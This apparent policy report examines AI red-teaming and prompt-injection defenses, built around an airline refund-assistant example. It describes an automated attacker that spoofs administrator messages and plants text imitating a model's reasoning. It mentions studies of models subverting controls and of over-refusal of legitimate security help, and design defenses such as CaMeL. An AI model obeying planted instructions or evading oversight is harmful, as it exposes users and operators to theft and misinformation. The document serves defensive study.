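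OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar problems using a copy of a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Practice against the target may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could try attacks out first. The contest fixed the scenarios in advance, and OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

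OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some groups of tasks, including everything that involved coding agents. The results depend a great deal on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
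| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks held back from training | The model resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |

These figures are less reassuring than the 0.05% failure rate OpenAI reports for direct injections. About one attack in nine still worked in the best of the held-back groups. But the improvement is large. OpenAI's hardest tests include planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

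GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so GPT-Red may not explain all of the improvement. But a smaller, controlled experiment supports OpenAI's explanation. Defenders trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 hadn't become safer simply by refusing more requests, and found its normal abilities unaffected. However, OpenAI sells the model and designed both the attacker and most of the tests.

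A company gets this protection without running any probes if it switches to GPT-5.6, but not if it stays on an older model. When OpenAI replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks on models it hadn't trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. GPT-Red has also had less training in attacks that unfold over several messages, and a passenger's conversation with the airline's assistant normally takes several messages.

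### 1,849 requests for help with hacking

Prompt injection harms an application's owner or users. Misuse tests check whether the model would help its user harm someone else. In September 2026, Scale AI, which sells such testing to AI laboratories, companies and governments, ran 1,849 misuse prompts on six models. Oathout and colleagues at Scale published the results in November.

People wrote all the prompts, each a single message. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, giving such replies to 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

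The two best models scored under 1%, so the judge must rarely have flagged their harmless replies by mistake. If it had wrongly flagged 5% of them, neither model could have scored that low. False alarms may have been more common for the open-weight model, because a detailed account of how ransomware works, which could serve to teach or to plan an attack, is harder to judge than a flat refusal.

A model can also achieve a low violation rate by refusing everything. Oathout and colleagues treat the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. A security team scans its own network for ways in with the same tool an attacker would use. In their full method, graders therefore score the request before they read the reply, and then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. If a model writes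 a working scanner, the finding is rated medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

The model receives only what the user typed, and users can lie. A company that sells security software could check that a customer owns the network before allowing a scan. Model developers can do some checking too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

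Scale recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and having experts judge what it built. Its own test fell short of this, and because it used single messages, it may understate what a patient attacker could get. But the difference between 44% and less than 1% is too large to dismiss, and no test of an airline's assistant would have revealed it.

The result also exposes a weakness in repairing models upstream. The repair protects the products built on that model, but an attacker can switch to another model. Oathout and colleagues expect attackers to do this when a closed model refuses their requests. Supporters of model testing can reply that developers should also test open-weight models before release, while they can still change them. Webster fears that legal duties of this kind would stop companies from releasing open models at all.

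### What the developer can't test

OpenAI accepts that its tests of models are incomplete. It says the "ultimate test" of a red-teamer is to attack a real system without fully knowing how it works. It plans to keep using human and outside red teams, layered safeguards and live monitoring. It also notes that some of its tests overstate how often a real attacker would succeed, because they leave out the safeguards around the model.

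GPT-Red manipulated the vending machine by adding false details to a message so that it seemed to come from a trusted administrator. Training can make a model less likely to act on such messages, but it can't teach the model who the administrators are. The machine's operator knows, and can have ordinary code check the sender's account before any price changes. Similarly, the developer of the airline's model could learn about the airline's data, permissions and passengers only by testing the assistant with the airline's help.

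### What the law asks of whom

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to model developers and application builders. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do.

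The Act's duties for applications depend on how the applications are used. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, for example, generally counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage its risks, test it, keep records and make human oversight possible. The organization that uses it must assign people to oversee it. The duties for models already apply, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

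California's SB 53 covers only the developers of frontier models. Besides reporting critical incidents, the largest developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and uses outside evaluators as part of it.

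The airline's assistant probably falls outside both sets of testing duties, so neither law requires anyone to attack its refund tool before launch. SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that only rents a model, and a chatbot that handles refunds is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, which would mainly require the airline to tell passengers that they are talking to a machine. The airline can still be liable under ordinary negligence rules if the assistant misleads a passenger, as Air Canada was when its chatbot misled Jake Moffatt.

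## The case for letting outside researchers and the public test

Webster wants the airline's engineers to have good tools, and the AI Act makes the developers of the largest models run adversarial tests. In both cases, the company that built the system decides what to test and whether to disclose the results. Many researchers think people outside the company should be able to test it too, including people the company would never invite.

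If an airline's refund assistant pays refunds it shouldn't, the airline loses money and wants to know, but it has little reason to look for wrongly refused refunds, which save it money. Its engineers may also be unable to see a failure. For example, a team that works in English won't notice that the assistant misstates the refund policy in Tagalog. If the airline does find such a problem, it can keep the report to itself.

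*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found in models after release. Attackers could use languages with little training data, use persuasion, or strip out a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Its 23 authors would benefit from the access they ask for, but they also know the obstacles first-hand.

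### What stops an outsider

Suppose a researcher at a consumer group wants to test whether the assistant gives Tagalog speakers correct answers and whether a planted booking note can trigger a refund.

Her testing would probably break a contract. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaks. The airline's terms would surely also forbid planting instructions in a booking.

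A company can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no refunds, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Bans like these deter academics, who need their accounts for other work, more than thieves who can open new accounts with stolen cards.

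She could also face a lawsuit. In the United States, companies can sue over unauthorized access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over getting around technical protections under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is unsettled, but OpenAI has argued, in its dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only tests for security flaws, which include the planted note but not the bad advice in Tagalog.

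Some researchers told Longpre and colleagues that these risks led them to put off studies, choose milder attacks or share their findings only with friends. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and attack without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already do such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting and may understate the problem.

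### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

The paper proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. One is a *legal safe harbor*, in which the company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its disclosure policy, and waives the terms that would forbid the work. The promise would cover testing for any behavior the usage policy prohibits, not only for security flaws. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" on that point.

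In return, the researcher must test only what the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. If she comes across another person's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

A *technical safe harbor* protects a researcher's account. To provide one, the company could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access keys. It could trace each key to the organization that issued it, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could offer an appeal with stated reasons and, ideally, independent review. Longpre and colleagues concede that vetting by partners would achieve little if the company chose only a few partners or left out its critics.

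Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places regardless of purpose, so the paper also recommends that governments set clear rules. Legislators have been slow to protect even the related work of using AI to look for flaws in other software. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbor for such work in the ten US state bills it examined.

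Applications add a difficulty that the paper doesn't address. A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so if the model's developer promised not to sue the consumer researcher, the airline still could. Under the paper's draft wording, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith if someone else sued her, which might help her defense but wouldn't prevent the lawsuit. Her probes could also trigger the developer's misuse monitoring and get the airline's account suspended, which would cut off every passenger's access to the application. She therefore needs the airline to promise not to sue her, and the airline needs an understanding with the developer that her testing won't get its account suspended.

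### What bug bounties pay for

A *bug bounty* is a reward for reporting a flaw. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bounty programs by early 2024, and some came with a safe harbor that covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, but not jailbreaks, hate speech or misinformation. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

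Rewards have grown since, and OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It is also planning a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Contests pay for some of the findings that bounties have left out. Gray Swan, an AI security company, is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

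For an outsider, a program's scope matters more than its top prize. Security bounties exist to find flaws like the missing ownership check in the refund tool. The 2024 programs would not have covered the Tagalog answers, although those might cost a larger number of passengers money.

### A flaw with thousands of owners

If the researcher finds that the assistant obeys her planted note, other products built on the same model may have the same weakness, but she can't tell which ones. Longpre and colleagues found that companies varied widely in whether they answered reports and how they handled them.

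Coordinated disclosure is the cybersecurity procedure for telling several owners about a flaw before the public hears of it, and it is complicated even for ordinary software. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a set of flaws from October with a famous one in the internet's address system, and expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine the same shared code. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, sells help with disclosure, but the prediction is plausible. With an AI model, the developer is the obvious coordinator because it knows its customers. But if it warns 5,000 companies in confidence, the information will probably leak.

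The owners also need time to fix flaws. The 2024 proposal gives 90 days as the usual period, which now looks long for ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, has dropped its policy of allowing 90 days for a fix plus 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI find the same flaws sooner and can work out an attack from a published fix almost at once. Anthropic has cut its window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

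Thirty days is plenty of time to add the ownership check, but it may not help with a model's tendency to obey planted text, which nobody knows how to remove completely. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, handles this better than a single deadline does. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Developers get advance warning of these vulnerabilities. The policy puts most problems with a model's conduct in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". In the airline's case, publishing the missing check early would help thieves, while publishing the bad Tagalog answers early would mainly help passengers.

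### Inviting the public after the system is built

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied what happens when companies and nonprofits invite the wider public, not just researchers, to test generative AI. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants between August 2023 and May 2024, and observed three events: the DEF CON exercise in 2023, an expert test of election misinformation in January 2024, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024. They found interviewees through their own networks and referrals from other interviewees, so the sample isn't representative. One of the two organizations behind the study had also helped host the DEF CON event.

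Some organizers valued the public for its local knowledge. One who recruited community college students said that every college has its own odd data and local problems, and that involving them had "moved this concept of red-teaming into application testing". That is a good argument for inviting passengers to test the airline's assistant. But organizers can waste this knowledge by giving testers a list of harms. At DEF CON, participants received 21 categories of harm. One practitioner observed that people given a list tend to fall back on it, even when they are free to look elsewhere.

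Participants had mixed feelings. A student at DEF CON liked the idea of changing who has power over AI, but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". A participant in Tulsa found the event too advanced for beginners and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby". Contract testers, who worked for the companies directly, rarely learned what happened to their findings.

Singh and colleagues object most to the timing, because the public gets to judge systems that companies have already built but has no say in those still under development. They compare this with flagging posts on social media, since both turn people's concerns into labels in a dataset. Passengers at such an event could show that the airline's assistant gives bad advice about refunds, but nobody would ask them whether they would rather talk to a clerk.

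Developers can answer that they are always working on the next model, so complaints about the current one shape its successor. An expert on AI risk who helped to organize a public event doubted that most people want to be involved in the details, saying "they just want to be protected." Both points have some force for models, but less for applications. One auditor told the researchers that developers won't fully retrain a large language model because of one exercise, since doing so costs millions of dollars. The airline, by contrast, could spend a few afternoons meeting passenger groups before its engineers write any code.

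The study also proposes judging failures by whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of safety". This means that the person expected the system to be safe, for example because they were using it as its owner intended, and that the public would consider that expectation reasonable. Jake Moffatt, who believed Air Canada's chatbot, meets both conditions. The standard is vague, but it protects people who weren't attacking the system.

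### Two openings in 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access this year. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance recruits specialists for the company's own red-teaming and funds 18 university labs on six continents. OpenAI's embedded assessments place staff from outside organizations in its offices.

OpenAI had already invited outside experts to test its models, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. In September 2026 chief executive Sam Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations taking part. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned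 behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | External Red Team Alliance | Embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | Microsoft | OpenAI, which also approves each Transluce staff member |
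| What they examine | The labs set their own questions; the specialists join Microsoft's tests of AI systems | Models, training and internal safeguards, not customers' products |
| What they may see | The gifts carry no stated right to see inside Microsoft's products | Selected unreleased models, internal tests and records |
| Who pays | Microsoft, through unrestricted gifts to the labs | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
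| What they may publish | No stated limits on the labs | Reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

The terms of OpenAI's program are unusually public because the assessors insisted on explaining them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can request more access, that OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and that Transluce will report each refusal. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

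*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar terms for Apollo. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like". The pilots are also short, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two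 months earlier, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks it breaks Altman's promise, which seems fair. Four outside groups will see evidence no outsider could have collected through a chat window. If they publish what OpenAI refused to show them, readers can judge how much to trust the results.

Siva Kumar says Microsoft's gifts of money to labs aren't meant to steer research toward product requirements, so a lab can presumably publish whatever it finds. But a lab that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. Some of the labs also study how AI can help defenders, which isn't red-teaming.

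In both programs the company chooses the outside testers, an arrangement Longpre and colleagues considered inadequate in 2024. Neither program would help the consumer researcher, who wants to test an airline's AI application.

### Noise, harm and impostors

Companies that invite reports from anyone receive a lot of bad ones. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the code-sharing site now runs a public program and a private one. Suppose the airline gets 500 reports a month, each takes half an hour to check, and 2% are real. It would spend 250 hours a month to find ten flaws, or 25 hours per flaw.

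The airline can reduce that burden by giving researchers a test copy of the assistant and accepting only reports of attacks that work again when software replays them on that copy. Automatic replay would work better for the ownership check than for the Tagalog answers, which a Tagalog speaker has to read. A private program also reduces the number of poor reports, but it requires the airline to choose the testers again.

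Outsiders can do harm even when they mean well. Singh and colleagues recall a television station in St. Louis whose journalists tested security at local schools without adequate precautions and caused a lockdown and panic. A researcher who tried the refund attack on a stranger's real booking could expose the stranger's travel plans and cancel the trip. The rules in the 2024 proposal forbid this. She can instead buy two tickets in the names of consenting colleagues, or use the airline's test copy.

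The complaint that companies get this work cheaply is harder to answer. Contests usually pay only the winners, and a volunteer who spends a week reading violent or sexual output has no employer to offer counseling. Longpre and colleagues rightly call a safe harbor a precondition for subsidized access, but someone else would still have to provide the subsidy. Payment can also compromise a tester's independence, which gave Transluce a reason to refuse OpenAI's money. Public funding, or a pooled fund whose contributors don't choose the recipients, would avoid part of that conflict of interest.

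Finally, an attacker could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbor depends on what people do, so someone who steals a refund has broken the rules and can still be sued, even if he claims to be a researcher. That works for the promise not to sue, but the promise not to ban is riskier, because bans limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose an attacker's planted note works 2% of the time. If the airline closes his account after 20 independent tries, he has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 98% if he gets 200 tries.

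How much this matters depends on what is being tested. The airline can cap refunds on exempt accounts or confine researchers to a test copy that pays out no real money, though an impostor could still practice on the copy. The developer of a model that can help make a weapon has no such option, because the harm comes from the answer itself, which can't be taken back. Tests of that kind should require vetting before access, which the 2024 proposal treats as one option.

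## The case that safer design matters more than more testing

Letting more people test AI products should reveal more failures, but critics of red-teaming doubt that this makes the products much safer. Some say companies and officials expect too much of the practice. Security engineers would often rather limit the damage a fooled model can do than keep looking for new ways to fool it.

### Silver bullet or security theater

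In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI red-teaming was security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They studied public accounts of six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and early Claude models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They also read the comments sent to NIST by companies, academics and civil society groups.

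The six exercises differed in almost every respect. Some testers looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some experts worked for months, sometimes on a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whichever attack was easiest. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

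The research papers had a different bias, towards harms that people define in different ways, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with these harms, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private information. Leaks are probably a bigger risk for an airline than hate speech.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater. They don't call red-teaming useless, and in all six cases they examined, it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They saw only what companies chose to disclose, and they mainly considered tests of models, all from 2023 or earlier. Their criticism applies best to public claims. For example, if an airline announces only that it has red-teamed its assistant, passengers can't tell whether anyone tried to steal a refund.

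The paper recommends that every report state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. It also lists questions for each stage of an exercise. Before testing, the airline would have to say how much risk it accepts. During the test, it would check whether the testers' resources resemble a real attacker's. Afterwards, it would name the person responsible for each repair. Even companies experienced in red-teaming had asked NIST for concrete guidance of this kind.

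### Questions for every stage

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that most testers start after the important decisions have been made, a problem that better reporting wouldn't fix. At the paper's micro level, which is close to current practice, testers look for the model's limits, odd cases and inherent risks, using a catalog of 12 strategies and 35 techniques that other researchers compiled from interviews. The macro level follows the system from inception to retirement and needs lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers.

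At inception, the airline would state what the assistant must never do. At the design stage, the team would check that staff can stop the assistant and see why it paid a refund. Later the team would ask who can alter the booking records, whether the software relies on compromised components, and what happens if an update fails halfway. During maintenance, it would check whether staff have started ignoring alerts after months of false alarms. When the airline retires the assistant, it has to decide what to do with years of passengers' conversations.

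Findings at each level should guide work at the other. If model testers find that the model follows instructions in planted notes, the macro-level team should find out who can write notes. If that team learns that travel agents can, the model testers should try text that looks like a travel agent's.

The paper reports no trial of this scheme and says that coordinating it would be hard. It also uses "red-teaming" for much of what other people call project management, which adds to the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues complain about. But the early questions can take very little work. If the airline decides at inception that the assistant will only fill in a refund form for a clerk, an attacker who tricks the model can't make it send money.

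### Assume that someone will fool the model

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as NIST does, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it.

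David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A filter that blocks known attack phrases won't solve this, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defenses that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

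Finding more attacks is still useful. Suppose the developer trains the model on new attacks, and the planted note's success rate falls from 2% to 0.05%. Over 200 independent tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from about 98% to about 10%. But if the refund tool can pay only the original card, and its code is correct, there is no chance of it sending money to the attacker's card.

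OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar argument using the example of a human customer service agent. Customers sometimes lie to or threaten the agent, so the employer uses software to limit the refunds the agent can give. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the same job, and to build those.

### What the refund tool needs

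Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Under this rule, the airline's refund tool could send refunds only to the original card and open only the passenger's own bookings. Ordinary code can enforce both limits once the passenger has logged in.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend this kind of restriction for a furniture shop's chatbot, so that one customer can't return another's order. They expect that a booking assistant, a similar case, would be just as useful with only its user's access. The airline's agent would become somewhat less useful. A father may want a refund for his daughter's ticket, and the original card may have expired, so the airline needs another way to handle such requests.

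*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that software must make authorization decisions by fixed rules, before the model sees any data. An instruction in the system prompt to refund only the passenger's own bookings isn't a substitute for those rules.

Least privilege doesn't stop every planted note, because a note can make the assistant misuse the passenger's own permissions, for instance to cancel her return flight. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who can write a booking note can't cancel flights, so the assistant can't either once it has read the note. But applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from helping anyone whose booking contains a note.

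### Keeping notes away from decisions

The airline can avoid this problem by separating the part of the assistant that reads notes from the part that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The table applies these designs to the airline.

| Design | How the airline could use it | What it gives up or leaves open |
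|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It can't handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before opening the booking | It can't change the plan, and a note can still alter the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each hotel receipt and returns only a number, and ordinary code adds them up | It suits only tasks that split into parts, and a receipt can still give a false amount |
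| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees the notes, while another reads the notes but has no tools | The reading model can still return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program, which then runs on the booking data | A note can still alter the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The software turns the passenger's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply | The reply ignores anything the query left out |

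The best-known version of "code then execute" is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. At the airline, a simplified program might look like this:

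```
booking = find_booking(logged_in_passenger)
reason  = quarantined_model("Why did she cancel?", booking.notes)
if policy_allows(booking.fare_type, reason):
    refund(booking.id, booking.original_card)
```

A note that demands payment to another card reaches only the quarantined model, which may return a false reason but can't add a line to the program. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. A rule could therefore stop the assistant from emailing one passenger's passport number to another.

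With CaMeL, a false reason in the notes could still make the program pay a refund that the policy doesn't allow, though only to the original card. The airline would need to confirm the reason somewhere else. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but the user may be the thief, so the airline still needs the ownership check.

Some forms of separation are much simpler. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers never to put untrusted text in their own instructions, which take priority over the user's messages. The airline could follow that advice without redesigning anything.

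### The cost in usefulness

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe what each design loses but don't measure it. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs another query. A coding agent in their safest design sees only a formal description of outside code, with no explanations or examples.

Later researchers measured how much security defenses reduce task completion. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave 112 professional tasks to systems of several cooperating agents, using five models, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In *SPA* (2026), a defense that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses cut success on ordinary tasks from 53% to 29% and successful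 attacks from 0.4% to zero.

The design reduced usefulness by 24 points and successful attacks by only 0.4 points. But those attacks came from a fixed benchmark, which can't measure the value of a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might still succeed against GPT-5.5, even though it resisted every injection in 949 test runs without CaMeL.

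CaMeL also makes agents ten to a hundred times slower, according to *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defense. A three-second reply would take between 30 seconds and five minutes, and few passengers would wait that long in a chat window.

Many defenses also can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, including most of the 41 reviewed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). An office assistant that has to "do what this email asks" needs that ability. A refund assistant mostly doesn't, because the airline knows the permitted steps in advance, so strict design limits its usefulness less.

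### Asking a clerk

Some actions are risky enough that a person should approve them. Suppose the airline pays 2,000 refunds a day, and 400 of them exceed its $100 limit. Reviewing those 400 for three minutes each would take clerks 20 hours a day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a clerk who has already approved 150 refunds is a weak safeguard.

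Fixed limits can reduce the number of approval requests. If code has already confirmed the owner, the fare and the original card, clerks may need to see only the exceptions, such as expired cards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that defenses with fixed rules made agents less dependent on human approval. An agent that took the rules into account when planning also completed more tasks than agents that didn't.

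The clerk also needs reliable information, so the approval screen should show the amount, booking and card from the tool call itself. A summary written by the fooled model may describe a theft as a routine refund.

### Designs contain mistakes too

Supporters of testing can reply that engineers also make mistakes when they design defenses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue that looked cautious, but an action could bypass the person while the system reported that approval existed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL's use of Python makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

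Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped create CaMeL, found a more serious gap. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database made the system email the data to an outside address as well. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the coordinating agent had copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request. The researchers then added a separate channel for untrusted data, and none of their test attacks succeeded.

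The airline could make the same mistake if it split its assistant into a booking agent and a refund agent. Testing each agent alone might find nothing, so someone has to attack the whole application. Testing can also reveal that the engineers forgot to build a limit. NVISO lists broken access control, the type of flaw in the airline's refund tool, among the problems that security red-teaming uncovers.

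People who promote testing tools don't generally claim that tests can replace fixed limits on what agents can do. In the a16z conversation, Webster compared a model to a database and said developers could make many dumb decisions about the access they give it. OpenAI, which now owns Promptfoo, recommends such limits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the company also uses successful attacks to improve both the model and the defenses around its browser agent.

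Limits on actions also do little for a passenger who receives bad advice. The refund tool could be secure while the assistant misstates the policy in Tagalog or ignores a request for insulin. Software by Nikolaou and colleagues partly addresses this by checking an agent's plan before it runs. It can require that the plan eventually produce a desired result, which CaMeL's own rules can't easily express. The airline could require every refund request to end in a payment, a stated reason or a transfer to a clerk, but someone who speaks Tagalog would still have to check whether a reason given in Tagalog was true.

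## Does a model's test result predict how an application behaves?

The limits on the airline's refund tool work whichever model the airline rents. The assistant's advice depends much more on the model, which its developer has already tested. If the developer's results predict how applications behave, the airline can choose a safe model and do little testing of its own. Otherwise, every application needs its own test, as Webster argues.

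*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes traditional safety engineering as "downstream" because it assesses a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads with particular speed limits. Work on frontier AI is mostly "upstream" because it considers dangers that don't depend on a specific use, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

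A model's test result can predict an application's behavior in more than one way. A model that fails 0.3% of the time in the developer's test might also fail 0.3% of the time in the airline's assistant. Or the failure rates might change while the models' ranking stays the same. The airline can choose between two models using only the ranking, but it needs the failure rate to decide whether to launch.

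### The same models with and without documents

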